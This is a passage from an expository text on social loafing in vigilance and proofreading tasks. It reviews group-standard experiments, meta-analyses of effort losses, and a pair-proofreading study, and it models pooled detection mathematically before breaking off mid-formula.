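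Workers' private interest in their own performance does not reliably prevent loafing on a long watch. It may be enough if they can easily learn how they did, but is less likely to be if they have to keep their own records. It also seems to add little when someone else is checking their work. In his chapter for *Social Influence*, Harkins reports that when people can judge their own performance and others can judge it too, the prospect of being judged by others replaces their interest in judging themselves, even when experimenters give them a greater personal stake in the result.

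### A standard for the group

These experiments concerned the evaluation of one person's output. But people in loafing experiments also produce an output as a group, and Harkins and Szymanski pointed out in 1989 that participants had never had a standard for judging it. A group told that it detected 130 signals can't tell how well it did unless it also knows how many signals there were or how many signals other groups detected.

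Harkins and Szymanski asked whether people would work harder if their group could evaluate its own result. They drew on theories, including one by Goethals and Darley, that the possibility of evaluation can itself motivate people. According to Seitchik and Harkins, people may want to evaluate themselves to find out how able they are and to confirm a good opinion of themselves. If people care about their groups in the same way, a group standard should reduce loafing even when individual contributions remain hidden.

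Harkins and Szymanski ran two experiments, one with an optimizing task and one with a maximizing task. The optimizing task was vigilance, and Shepperd lists the work among studies of visual vigilance. Harkins and Szymanski pooled participants' outputs, as in an ordinary collective condition, but gave the group a standard against which it could judge its combined result. The loafing effect disappeared in both experiments.

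Using both kinds of task makes the finding more convincing. A standard could simply encourage people to keep producing on a maximizing task, but they have to watch more carefully to do well on a vigilance task. But if the score was the difference between a count and the true number, people could also have improved it by changing how readily they reported signals.

In a vigilance task, the experimenter can give a group an objective standard, which is the number of signals that appeared, or a social standard, which is how earlier groups performed. A group that detected 130 of 160 signals would learn from the objective standard that it had missed 30, and from the social standard that it had done better than a typical group, which detected 120.

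It also matters when people learn the true number of signals. If they know it beforehand, they can use it as a target while they watch. Someone who expects 40 signals and has reported only 15 by the middle of the session may start reporting doubtful ones, and would then miss fewer signals without paying any more attention. Promising the number for the end of the session is a cleaner test of evaluation potential, because members know they will be able to evaluate their result but have no number to aim for.

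A more serious difficulty is that a group standard may also be an individual one. If four people watch the same 40 signals and the experimenter adds their counts, a perfect total is 160. Anyone who knows this can divide by four and compare his own count with 40. He would then be evaluating himself, and Harkins and Szymanski had already found in 1988 that self-evaluation was enough to prevent loafing. He would not need any interest in the group. Members could make the same comparison on a maximizing task if they knew the average total for earlier groups and assumed that everyone contributes equally.

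To rule this out, an experimenter would have to keep members from working out a standard for themselves. He could tell them that each person would see a different number of signals, perhaps 25, 35, 45 and 55, without revealing the numbers. The group could still evaluate its combined count against the total of 160, but a member who reported 30 signals would not know whether he had found nearly all of his or just over half. If loafing disappeared under these conditions, people would have to be working for the sake of the group's result.

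Shepperd places the finding in a wider theory of motivation, in which people work hard if they value the outcome and believe their effort will affect it. Evaluation is one of several things that can give the outcome value. He cites Harkins and Szymanski's group-standard study alongside a 1981 experiment by Williams with students at a secretarial school. Students who believed the experimenter would combine their typing speed with that of three randomly chosen students typed more slowly than students working individually. Those grouped with three friends they had chosen tended to type faster than the individuals. Pride in the group or a sense of duty towards it could explain both results. A group standard might then motivate people by letting them take pride in a good result, and it might have less effect on people who don't care about their group.

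Other experiments show that people can keep working hard on pooled tasks for reasons unrelated to evaluation. In a 1986 study by Brickner, Harkins and Ostrom, students wrote down their thoughts about a proposal for compulsory final-year examinations. Students working in pairs produced more thoughts if they believed the examinations would affect them than if the proposal was for another college or for a date after they had graduated. The chance of being evaluated is therefore not the only thing that can prevent loafing, and people do not always loaf without it.

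A group reward can also reduce loafing, but the best example combines the reward with a standard. In a 1989 experiment by Shepperd and Wright, participants listed uses for an object individually or as anonymous members of a group. The experimenters told some of them how many uses they, or their group, should be able to produce, based on their earlier scores on a creativity test. Reaching that number let them leave early and skip a tedious memory task. Group members listed fewer uses than individuals when neither had this incentive, but as many when both did.

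Shepperd treats this as evidence that the reward motivated group members. But the creativity scores also told them what a good total would be, and Harkins and Szymanski's result suggests that this standard alone might have been enough. A control group could test this by receiving the same standard but no reward for meeting it. If its members still loafed, a standard would not always be enough to motivate a group.

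The scoring rule could also limit what a group standard achieves, because practical checking is usually closer to a disjunctive task than to an additive one. If two people each find 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they will find 96%. If their standard is 90%, one of them could let his hit rate fall to 50% and they would still meet it. A standard for pooled detection therefore has to be demanding, or members will have reason to think they have already done enough.

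### Evaluating a team without giving it a standard

Later research on shared monitoring appears to contradict the group-standard finding that evaluating the group prevents loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports experiments in which people who shared the job of checking an automated system, and knew that only the team's performance would be evaluated, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone.

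The two findings are compatible if it matters whether group members can compare their own performance with a standard. Harkins and Szymanski gave the group a standard it could use. Members told only that someone would evaluate their team did not know how many failures there would be or how many a good team finds, so only the evaluator would know whether they had done well. They were in much the same position as people in an ordinary collective condition, who loaf even though the experimenter can usually judge the group's total.

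This explanation is plausible, but there are at least two others. Either partner could catch a failure, so the monitors may have felt that their own checks were dispensable. They also had other tasks to do at the same time, so making a check that a partner might also be making took time from that work. A person with a single screen to watch does not face this trade-off. A group standard would not remove either reason to do less.

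An experimenter could easily test these explanations against one another. Some teams would be told that they would learn afterwards how many failures had occurred and how many they had found together, while each person's checks stayed anonymous. Other teams would be told only that someone would evaluate their joint performance. If the first teams checked as often as people working alone, the missing standard would explain the loafing. If both sets of teams loafed equally, dispensability or the competing tasks would be a better explanation, and the experimenter could distinguish between those two by giving partners different instruments to monitor or by removing the other work.

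### When the number of signals is unknown

Experimenters can offer an objective standard, the number of signals present, because they put the signals there. An editor doesn't know how many misspellings a manuscript contains. This limits how far Harkins and Szymanski's results apply outside the laboratory, since the standard that made their vigilance participants work harder is often what a search is supposed to discover.

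A social standard avoids the need to know the true number of errors, but only if people check comparable material. Suppose that proofreaders usually find eight errors in a chapter. Someone who finds eight of ten errors has done well, but someone who finds eight of 16 also matches the average despite missing half. A person who finds only four might have been careless or might have received a well-written chapter. Having everyone check the same chapter would solve this problem, but duplicating work can itself encourage loafing.

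An organisation could instead plant known errors among the real ones and tell the checkers how many of these they found. This restores an objective standard for part of the material, and it works for teams as well as individuals. But a small number of planted errors gives an unreliable score. If one person has an 80% chance of finding each error and another has a 65% chance, the less careful person will find at least as many of ten planted errors as the other about 30% of the time. With 40 planted errors, this happens about 8% of the time. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, and false alarms can't be measured unless someone examines the checkers' other reports.

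An unreliable score might still motivate people at first, because the prospect of evaluation affects them before they receive any result. Participants in Harkins's experiments only had to believe that a comparison would be possible. Shepperd observes that the groups in this research usually consist of strangers who meet once or briefly, so they have little chance to learn whether the comparison is informative. Someone who checks the same kind of material every week has more chance to learn this, and if his scores rise and fall regardless of how carefully he works, he may start to ignore them. A standard that prevented loafing in his first week may then no longer prevent it after several months.

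## How large the effect is and what else could explain it

Many of the experiments described so far were designed to make loafing appear in one condition and disappear in another, and most had small samples. They show that the effect can occur, but not how large it usually is. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993), a meta-analysis of 78 studies, found a moderate loss in performance on average. Few of the results came from detection tasks, though, and people can perform worse in a group for reasons other than reduced effort.

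### What the average combines

To compare shouts, typing speeds and missed signals on one scale, Karau and Williams used an effect size called *d*. It is people's average performance when working individually minus their average when working collectively, divided by the standard deviation of their scores, so a positive *d* means people did worse collectively. The mean *d* was 0.44. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person working collectively does worse than about 67% of people working individually.

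This *d* divides a loss by the standard deviation between people, so it is different from *d′*, which measures sensitivity. In the invented figures used earlier, a watcher who discriminated less well in a group had a *d′* of 2.03 instead of 2.49. If *d′* had a standard deviation of 0.5 across watchers, that fall of 0.46 would be an effect size of 0.92. An effect size alone also doesn't show how many signals a group will miss. An effect of 0.44 lowers the hit rate by about five percentage points if the standard deviation of people's hit rates is 12 points, but by only about two if it is 5.

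Karau and Williams also grouped the results by what the original researchers had predicted. The mean effect was 0.76 where the researchers had predicted loafing and −0.01 where they had predicted none. If every comparison fell into one of these two groups, the first group made up about 58% of the weight in the overall mean of 0.44. If it had made up 80%, the overall mean would have been about 0.61, even if the effect within each group had stayed the same. The overall mean therefore depends partly on which experiments psychologists chose to run.

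Both 0.76 and −0.01 depend on the conditions researchers chose, so neither directly estimates how much people loaf when they share a monitoring job. Researchers usually predicted loafing when they set up conditions that encourage it, such as anonymous contributions to a pooled score. They predicted none when they removed one of those conditions, for instance by making each person's output identifiable, so −0.01 mostly shows that such remedies worked. Two factory inspectors may duplicate each other's checks and never learn what they both missed, which should encourage loafing. But they may also sign their reports and face serious consequences if a fault gets through, which should discourage it.

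Journal articles reported larger effects than unpublished studies did. Editors may have preferred clear results, or researchers may not have submitted weak ones, and either would push the published average above the true one. The unpublished studies could also have used noisier measures, which would make a real loss look smaller. The difference alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but someone who reads only the journal articles may overestimate loafing.

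### How much of the evidence concerns detection

Only 14 comparisons measured perceptual effort, the kind that detection requires. Karau and Williams found no significant difference between types of effort, but 14 comparisons could easily fail to reveal a real one. If each had 20 people per condition and the true effect varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error for their mean would be about 0.27 in either direction. Loafing on perceptual tasks could then be 50% smaller or larger than on other tasks without the analysis detecting it.

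The features of a task that changed the size of the effect are more informative.

| Feature of the task | Mean *d* |
|---|---|
| Each member's contribution is unique | 0.03 |
| Contributions may be redundant | 0.49 |
| Evaluation of the group is possible | 0.03 |
| Evaluation of the group is not possible | 0.48 |
| Simple task | 0.47 |
| Complex task | −0.11 |

The first four figures agree with experiments that used detection tasks. Harkins and Petty's anonymous watchers did worse only when they shared a quadrant, and Harkins and Szymanski eliminated loafing by giving the group a standard. But the table compares different studies, and those in which people made unique contributions may differ from the others in many ways. Also, if Karau and Williams could classify every comparison, the overall mean of 0.44 implies that only about a tenth of the weight came from tasks with unique contributions,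 and about a tenth from tasks with group evaluation.

Two people who check the same page make redundant contributions, so 0.49 seems to fit their situation better than 0.03. If their employer also evaluates the pair's combined result, the table supports both a substantial loss and almost none. Averaging the two figures wouldn't resolve this conflict, because only studies that combine redundant work with group evaluation can show which is right.

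The estimate for complex tasks comes from seven comparisons. On the same assumptions about sample size and variation, its margin of error would be nearly 0.4, so it is compatible with either a moderate gain from working collectively or a modest loss. Harkins treated vigilance as a simple task, so the 0.47 estimate would apply to it. Checking whether a long argument is sound is probably a complex task, and seven comparisons are far too few to conclude that people won't loaf on it.

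### The Collective Effort Model

Karau and Williams explained these patterns with their Collective Effort Model. According to the model, people work hard if they believe that effort will improve their performance, that better performance will bring some outcome, and that the outcome is worth having. Motivation is the product of these three factors, so a person has no reason to try if any of them is zero.

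Working in a group adds steps between a person's performance and his reward. His performance has to improve the group's performance, the group has to benefit from the improvement, and he has to receive a share of the benefit. Suppose a proofreader's partner finds 80% of the errors, and the two miss errors independently. On average, only one in five of the errors the proofreader finds is one his partner missed. If they share the credit equally, his expected reward for each find is a tenth of what it would be if he worked alone. According to the model, the reward would have to be worth ten times as much to him to be equally motivating. Few proofreaders calculate like this, but the example shows how overlapping work and shared credit, both ordinary features of group work, can together remove most of the incentive.

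The model can also explain why being identifiable kept people careful in Harkins and Petty's experiment even when others duplicated their work. An identifiable watcher's reputation depends on his own performance, whatever his partners find. A group standard instead lets members value the group's result, but it doesn't make anyone's contribution less redundant.

The model's breadth is also a weakness. Researchers can attribute almost any change in effort to one of the three factors, and they can choose which one after seeing the results. For example, the doorknob result could mean that students felt needed or that they enjoyed a hard problem, and the model fits both explanations. To test the model properly, experimenters have to measure the factors separately or hold some of them constant, much as Shepperd recommended for dispensability and the value of a contribution.

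### Worse performance without less effort

Experimenters usually infer effort from performance, but participants' own reports of effort give this inference little support. In Karau and Williams's analysis, people reported only slightly less effort when they worked collectively (mean *d* = 0.11). They may not have noticed that they were trying less, or they may not have wanted to admit it. The difference would also be small if something other than effort had lowered their performance.

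In a later meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) found that people who worked harder in a team also reported working harder, whereas people who worked less hard did not report working less. Self-reports can therefore reflect a change in effort, so crude questions are a less likely explanation for the small figure. People seem more willing to report extra effort than slacking, although some of the losses may have other causes. Either way, an employer can't find out whether a double check has made people careless just by asking them.

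One alternative explanation is that working collectively lowers arousal. Social facilitation researchers have proposed that being observed or evaluated makes people more alert and tense, which helps with simple or well-practised tasks but interferes with difficult ones. People whose work is pooled into a group total should feel less of this pressure. They might then do worse on an easy task without deciding to try less hard, and better on a difficult one.

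In 1985, Jackson and Williams had people work on simple and complex mazes. People who believed that their results would be combined with a co-worker's did worse on the simple mazes than people whose results stayed separate, but better on the complex ones. Reduced effort alone is a poor explanation for the better performance on the complex mazes. Lower arousal explains both results, but so does the possibility that worrying about evaluation distracts people from difficult tasks.

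Some of the evidence for the wider arousal theory is weak. A famous 1969 experiment by Zajonc, Heingartner and Herman supposedly showed that an audience helped cockroaches on a simple task and hindered them on a complex one. But according to *Replicating roaches*, a preregistered replication, the original researchers never tested statistically whether the audience's effect depended on the task's difficulty. That criticism doesn't affect Jackson and Williams's results with people, but it is a reason not to treat the theory as settled.

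On an ordinary watch, lower arousal and lower effort are hard to tell apart because both should make people miss more signals. Making the signals fainter might not help. They would be harder to see, but the watcher would still only have to notice them and press a button, whereas a complex maze requires a series of choices. An error-finding task that requires difficult reasoning would be a better test. Anonymous checkers should find more errors than identifiable ones if arousal is the cause, and fewer or, at best, as many if effort is.

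A partner can also change how people search without making them less attentive. *Collaboration during visual search* compared pairs who looked for a target together with nominal pairs, in which two people work separately and the researchers pool their responses. The real pairs detected fewer targets, which looks like loafing, but they also made fewer false alarms. They had higher sensitivity and a stricter criterion than the nominal pairs, and this pattern remained when both kinds of pair worked with another person present. Paying less attention should have lowered their sensitivity.

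Some of the difference in criterion could come from pooling individual reports to form nominal pairs. Suppose two people each report 80% of targets and raise a false alarm on 5% of the other trials. If a report from either of them counts and their errors are independent, the nominal pair has a hit rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Its criterion is −0.23, compared with 0.40 for each person, although neither has become more willing to report a target. A real pair who discuss doubtful cases before answering would seem more cautious than a nominal pair even if they searched just as hard.

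### Supervision and fatigue

Comparisons between groups and solitary workers are also difficult to interpret because the workers may differ in how closely watched they feel. In *Examining social facilitation in vigilance*, Claypoole and Szalma (2017) studied how different kinds of social presence affect people on a vigilance task. They expected a supervisor's presence to improve performance but possibly increase workload and stress. People made fewer false alarms and responded faster when a supervisor was present. The abstract reports no improvement in hits.

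Fewer false alarms can mean either better discrimination or greater caution. The watcher with 80% hits and 5% false alarms might have only 3% false alarms when a supervisor is present. If his hit rate stays the same, his sensitivity rises from 2.49 to 2.72. If his hit rate falls to 74%, his sensitivity barely changes, to 2.52, and he has mainly become more reluctant to report signals. The faster responses count somewhat against greater caution, since people who want more evidence usually take longer to answer.

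A coactive control group largely avoids the supervision problem, but people in the collective condition may still feel less closely observed. If this makes them behave like Claypoole and Szalma's unsupervised watchers, they should make more false alarms and respond more slowly. If they instead stop watching for part of the session, they should make fewer false alarms. Reporting false alarms separately could distinguish these possibilities, but Harkins and Petty's combined error count could not.

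Fatigue is harder to separate from loafing because each may increase the other. In *Social loafing under fatigue* (1998), Hoeksema-van Orden and colleagues studied 64 male students who worked almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep. In the first experiment, students worked either individually or as a group, and performance deteriorated in both conditions but more in the group. Tiredness alone can't explain the difference, since everyone stayed awake and worked equally long.

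Tired people might still do worse in a group because others distract them. The second experiment made this explanation less likely by having everyone work in groups. The researchers told some students that each member's results would be made public, and others that only the group result would be. Performance deteriorated less when students expected public individual results. All the students worked in groups and expected some feedback, so the difference must have come from the kind of feedback.

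These results suggest that loafing may develop during a long shift even if people begin by working equally hard. A half-hour experiment could miss it. However, 64 students across two experiments is a small sample, especially since members of the same group influence one another and so aren't fully independent observations. Twenty hours without sleep is also far more tiring than most inspection work. Making individual results public lets students be judged by others, compare themselves with the rest of the group and learn their own score, and the second experiment doesn't show which of these motivated them.

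### Later meta-analyses and replications

Torka and colleagues' meta-analysis is much larger than Karau and Williams's, with 622 effect sizes and a total sample of 320,632. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they had less freedom to choose an analysis that suited the results. They found no average effect of teamwork on effort.

This doesn't mean that loafing has disappeared since 1993. Karau and Williams mainly reviewed research on loafing, while Torka and colleagues also included research on effort gains, in which people work harder in teams than alone. In TU Dortmund's press release *Teamarbeit und Motivation* (2021), Torka says that earlier researchers had usually studied gains and losses separately. Combining them can produce an average near zero even if both are real. The new average, like the earlier 0.44, depends on which kinds of studies were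 included.

The factors that changed the effect are more useful for designing a shared watch. Torka and colleagues found that the effect depended on how dispensable people's contributions were, whether they could compare themselves with teammates, and whether evaluation was possible. People showed either gains or losses depending on the levels of dispensability and social comparison. These findings draw on a much larger body of evidence and support the main conclusions of Harkins and Petty's and Kerr and Bruun's experiments. Torka and colleagues had also predicted differences between teams formed for the occasion and other teams, and between more and less meaningful tasks, but found none. Laboratory research's use of temporary groups of strangers may therefore be less of a problem than it seems.

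Appeals for unpublished data may also have reduced the bias towards published results. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Call for unpublished Data* asked researchers for unpublished data on effort gains and losses in teams, for a meta-analysis on the same subject. Such appeals help, but they can't recover studies that people have forgotten or don't want to share.

The size of the total sample is a poor guide to how much the meta-analysis can show about detection. Its abstract gives no separate estimate for vigilance or error finding, and does not state whether any of the studies used such tasks. Some of the largest datasets in this field come from sport. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances in individual and relay races. If the meta-analysis included a dataset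 like this, swimmers could make up most of its sample. Unlike relay swimmers, who perform in public, know their own times and can't leave their part of the race to a teammate, watchers may be anonymous, unaware of their misses and able to rely on a partner.

Replications of particular experiments are also scarce. *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a teaching chapter by Schimmel and Daniel from an open-science project, names Ingham's 1974 rope-pulling study as the replication of Ringelmann's work and mentions no preregistered one. Nobody appears to have published a preregistered replication of Harkins and Petty's vigilance experiment or of Harkins and Szymanski's. Newer experiments with checking tasks have had mixed results. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier laboratory work on quality control that found no loafing when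 the second checker could not see the first checker's ratings.

Anyone who repeats the vigilance experiments will have to decide in advance how to measure performance. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues had 130 students repeat Thomson and colleagues' task of responding to words for four-legged creatures. The students worked in a laboratory for about 12 minutes without the research assistant in the room. The original findings held up with measures corrected for rare false alarms, but not with the traditional ones. Two teams could therefore analyse the same loafing experiment and disagree about whether it had replicated.

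In both the original study and the replication, people who saw the confusable words that Thomson and colleagues added detected fewer of the real targets. A loafing study that uses these words would therefore have to show them to both the collective and the coactive group. Otherwise, lower detection caused by the harder task could be mistaken for loafing.

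## Proofreading experiments with individuals and pairs

A proofreader has more control over the work than someone watching a display, because an error stays on the page and the reader can slow down, go back or read the whole text again. A signal on a display lasts a moment, and a person who looks away misses it. Someone who loafs at proofreading may therefore read faster or skip a second reading. A second reading could be valuable, since *Proofreading familiar text* reports that people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew.

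Proofreading also often requires understanding the text. Readers can spot a surface error, such as a missing letter, from the word itself, but they have to follow the text to notice an error of meaning, such as "nurse" in a sentence about a doctor. Two people can read with equal care and find different errors because one looks closely at the words and the other follows the meaning.

Psychologists have compared individuals with pairs at proofreading, but no published experiment appears to have varied only whether the errors people found were pooled or could be traced to each person. The existing studies can show whether pairs find fewer errors than expected, but not whether their members try less hard.

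### The Tohoku University experiment

In *Why are four eyes better than two?* (2002), Nihei, Terashima and colleagues compared 16 undergraduates who proofread alone with 16 same-sex pairs who discussed the errors they found. All 48 students read the same two five-page Japanese passages, which Nihei had written and which contained 7,839 characters in total.

The researchers planted 20 errors. Ten were surface errors, in which they left out a character, swapped two characters or replaced a character with a similar-looking one. The other ten, which they called contextual errors, changed the meaning, for example by replacing "doctor" with "nurse" or "went" with "did not go".

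The students had to circle each error and write the correction beside it, but nobody told them what kinds of error to expect. Each pair shared one booklet so that the two members could not read separately. The instructions also forbade them to divide the work, for instance by having one person read the text aloud while the other checked it. Nihei and colleagues mention no time limit. The individuals took 18.2 minutes on average and the pairs took 27.6.

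The pairs found an average of 9.9 errors and the individuals 6.3, a statistically significant difference. Most of this difference came from surface errors, of which the pairs found 5.6 and the individuals 2.4. The pairs found 4.4 contextual errors and the individuals 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Individuals were significantly better at finding contextual errors than surface errors, while pairs were significantly better at finding surface errors than contextual ones.

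Nihei and colleagues concluded that people who discuss a text can find more errors than the sum of what two people find independently. They were responding partly to books on industrial safety that called double-checking hazardous. The researchers thought these warnings applied to checkers who do not talk to each other, and that collaboration could improve safety if the partners did not loaf, could exchange perspectives easily and made use of their differences.

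### What to compare a pair with

The experiment had no nominal pairs, so nobody measured what two people working separately would have found between them. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion, because a pair can find more errors than one person working alone but fewer than two people working separately. Suppose a text contains 20 errors. One person working alone finds 13 and another finds 9, with 6 errors found by both, so between them they find 16. Another two people, as able as the first two, proofread the text together and find 14.

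| Comparison | Errors found | Result for the real pair, which found 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two individuals | 11 | 3 more |
| Better of the two individuals | 13 | 1 more |
| Nominal pair, counting each error once | 16 | 2 fewer |
| Sum of the two individual scores | 22 | 8 fewer |

This pair would find more errors than one proofreader, but an editor who already employs two would do better to have them work separately. Adding the individual scores gives an unfair comparison because it counts six errors twice, and here the total exceeds the number of errors in the text. Only a comparison with the nominal pair shows whether working together helped or hindered these two people.

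Nihei and colleagues' claim holds up well for surface errors. The real pairs found 5.6 of them, more than the 4.9 that two average individuals would find if they never found the same one. But the claim does not hold for all errors together, because the real pairs found 9.9, fewer than 12.6, which is twice the individual average.

The individual averages also give a rough estimate of how nominal pairs would have done. Students working alone found, on average, 24% of the surface errors and 39% of the contextual ones. If every error of the same type was equally hard to find, the chance that two separate readers would both miss a given surface error is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 57%, so they would find 4.3 of the ten. If some errors were easier than others, the two readers would more often find the same ones, so their combined total would be lower. The table's estimates for separate readers are therefore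 upper limits, apart from sampling error.

| | Surface errors found, of 10 | Contextual errors found, of 10 | Total | Combined working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 18 minutes |
| Two readers in discussion | 5.6 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 55 minutes |
| Two separate readers, at most | 4.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 36 minutes |
| Three separate readers, at most | 5.7 | 7.7 | 13.4 | 55 minutes |

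On these estimates, discussion changed which errors people found more than how many they found. Suppose, more realistically, that readers were three times as likely to find half the errors of each type as the other half. Two separate readers would then find about 4.1 surface errors and 5.9 contextual ones. Their total of 10.0 is almost the same as the real pairs' 9.9, but the real pairs found more surface errors and fewer contextual ones. Overlap between the errors each reader finds cannot easily explain the shortfall on contextual errors. Even if individuals found five of the contextual errors 75% of the time and almost never found the other five, two separate readers would find 4.9, still more than the real pairs did.

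With 16 individuals and 16 pairs, each of these differences has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 errors, so the gain of 1.4 or 1.5 in one type and the loss in the other are only just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. This margin is correct only if the spreads Nihei and colleagues report for each error type are variances. They label them standard deviations, but their significance tests match the reported figures only if those figures are variances. They could settle the matter by combining the 16 individual booklets two at a time and counting each error once.

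Accounting for working time further weakens the case for discussion. A pair spent 55 person-minutes on the text, which is enough for three people to read it separately. Three separate readers might have found about as many surface errors as the pair and considerably more contextual ones. However, Nihei and colleagues do not report how often students marked something that was correct. Separate readers' false alarms would add up, whereas partners who talk can persuade each other to leave a correct word alone.

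In an earlier experiment, published in 1993, Riefer compared teams with people who worked separately. As Nihei and colleagues describe it, one member of each team read a passage aloud while the other followed silently. In the other condition, both people read two passages separately, one aloud and one silently. The two readers found as many errors separately as in a team, so Riefer concluded that team proofreading was not effective. Cushing and Bodner report in *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)* that reading aloud can improve proofreading without a partner, so having people read aloud in both conditions was a sensible precaution.

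Nihei and colleagues do not say whether Riefer counted an error once or twice when both separate readers found it. If he counted it twice, the separate readers found fewer distinct errors than the teams did, and team proofreading was better than he concluded. Nihei and colleagues object instead that the team members did not discuss the errors, so they had no chance to learn from each other. The results of the two experiments may be compatible if listening to a partner read helps little and discussing the errors helps more.

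### How discussion may have helped

Nihei and colleagues proposed that people normally read for meaning and automatically correct small faults in the words as they go. Someone reading this way can notice that the text has changed a doctor into a nurse but overlook a missing character. They argued that discussion broke this habit. When one partner pointed out a surface error, the other learned that the text contained such errors and began to look for them.

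Nihei and colleagues supported this with the time individuals took. Slower readers found more contextual errors (a correlation of 0.51) but tended to find fewer surface errors (−0.49, just short of statistical significance), which would make sense if they were concentrating on the meaning. Neither correlation was significant among the pairs, and Nihei and colleagues took this as a sign that discussion had stopped people relying on one style of reading. The evidence for this is weak, because the pairs' correlation for contextual errors was still 0.38, and 16 pairs are far too few to show that it differs from 0.51.

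The pairs also found more errors in the second half of the work than in the first, though this improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The individuals did not improve. One would expect this pattern if partners were teaching each other what to look for, but the video recordings gave less support for that explanation. Many pairs talked about kinds of error, and one student asked whether a wrong character counted, but these pairs found no more errors than pairs who never raised the subject. Nihei and colleagues suggest that students in the other pairs learned from the examples their partners marked.

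If that is right, the individuals did worse mainly because they did not know what they were looking for. An experimenter could test this by first showing individuals an example of each type of error. If they then found surface errors as often as the pairs did, the pairs' advantage would come from the information and not from having a partner. An editor could then give proofreaders that information in a one-page guide and let them work separately.

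The same explanation may account for the poor result on contextual errors. If discussion turned both partners' attention to the characters, neither was following the meaning as closely as a solitary reader would. The members of the most successful pair said afterwards that they had tended to find different types of error, so some pairs may have avoided this problem by dividing their attention. Editors could arrange this by asking one person to check the wording and another to check the sense. Each would then have a distinct contribution to make, which kept anonymous watchers careful in Harkins and Petty's experiment. However, only one person would be looking for each type of error.

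### Whether the members tried less hard

The pairs' apparent shortfall on contextual errors resembles social loafing, but coordination losses could also have caused it. The partners had to share a booklet and keep to the same page, so a slow reader may have had to move on early. Discussing a wrong character may have made both partners lose track of the passage's meaning. One partner may also have noticed a contextual error and let the other talk him out of it.

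Pairs found more than twice as many surface errors as individuals did, which would be unlikely if people in pairs were barely trying. But one partner may have done most of the work while the other agreed. Because each pair handed in a single booklet, the scores cannot show how much each member contributed.

To test for loafing, an experimenter would need to manipulate what proofreaders believe about their results. Rauzi (1988), in *The moderating effects of evaluation apprehension and group goals on social loafing*, used a suitable design but a different task. Eighty students in groups of four listed uses for common objects. Some groups believed the experimenter could compare their members' individual results, and some had a group goal. Groups with either condition produced more than groups with neither, although Rauzi questioned whether the groups with neither had been loafing. Proofreading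 was not among the tasks he listed from earlier loafing research, which ranged from judging poems and solving mazes to clapping and folding paper.

The task closest to proofreading that Rauzi discusses is numerical counting, which also requires accuracy. He cites a 1987 study by Matsui, Kakuyama and Onglatco in which pairs with a group goal did better than people who had set only individual goals. The researchers believed the group goal had overcome any loafing, but Rauzi notes that they presented no data to confirm this.

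An experimenter who adapted Rauzi's design to proofreading would have to set goals differently. Rauzi gave each group ten minutes to produce two and a half times as many uses as it had produced in five. But a text contains a limited number of errors. A group that found 85% of the errors in a short text could not find two and a half times as many in a text twice as long with twice as many errors, because that would be 106% of the errors in it.

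Measuring effort separately from results would also help. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* measured effort by multiplying the number of actions each person took by the average time each type of action required. On that measure, people in the largest groups put in about 30% less effort than people working independently. The method would not work well for proofreading, where someone can read a page carefully, find nothing and make no mark. An experimenter would need to record how long people spend on each page and how often they go back. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* takes a similar approach, measuring effort by the area people inspect and the time they take.

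A direct test would have everyone proofread the same text in separate booklets, with the same briefing on error types and no discussion. Half would believe that an editor would merge their marks anonymously with a partner's, and half that the editor would score each booklet separately. If the first group spent less time on each page and found fewer errors, loafing would be the most likely explanation. The experimenter should score surface errors (such as misspellings) separately from contextual errors (errors of meaning). Among Nihei and colleagues' individual readers, the faster ones found fewer contextual errors but, if anything, more surface errors. If loafing makes people read faster, they might therefore miss more contextual errors but catch more surface errors, and the total would barely change.

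## When a pooled result conceals individual misses

An editor who merges two proofreaders' marks into one list sees only the errors they found between them. The list can look good even when both have become careless, because each catches some errors the other misses. Whether a careless pair still does better than one careful person depends on how careless each has become and how often they miss the same errors.

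### How much two checkers can lose

Pooled detection, which counts an error as found if anyone reports it, follows a simple formula when misses are independent. If each checker *i* finds a share *pᵢ* of the errors, the group finds

*P* = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the checkers together.

Two people who each find 80% of errors together find 96%. If sharing the job makes them less careful and each now finds only 60%, each finds a quarter fewer errors, about the loss that *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports for people sharing a monitoring job. But the pair's total falls by only an eighth, to 84%. With four checkers, the same individual loss would be hard to notice, because the group's total would fall only from 99.8% to 97.4%. The change is much more obvious in the number of errors missed, which rises from 4 to 16 in every 100 for the pair.

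The pooled figure also doesn't show who made less effort. If two people miss errors independently, one who finds 80% and another who finds 20% will together find 84%, the same as two people who each find 60%.

If one person working alone finds a share *p* of the targets and each member of a pair finds a smaller share *w*, the pair misses as many as the person alone when (1 − *w*)² = 1 − *p*, or *w* = 1 − √(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.80, *w* is about 0.55, so the second person adds nothing once each member finds about 31% fewer targets than he would alone.

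| One person alone finds | Each of two must find | Loss at which the pair is no better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

The better a single checker is, the less loafing it takes to cancel the benefit of adding another. If each person in a pair misses a quarter of the errors they would have found alone, the pair beats one careful person only when that person finds less than about 89% of the errors. However, someone who finds 99% is probably looking for obvious errors, and might still catch most of them with less care. The losses in the bottom rows may therefore be less likely than they appear.

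### Errors that both people miss

All these figures assume that one person's miss makes the other's no more likely. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, two people who each find a share *p* will both miss

(1 − *p*)² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

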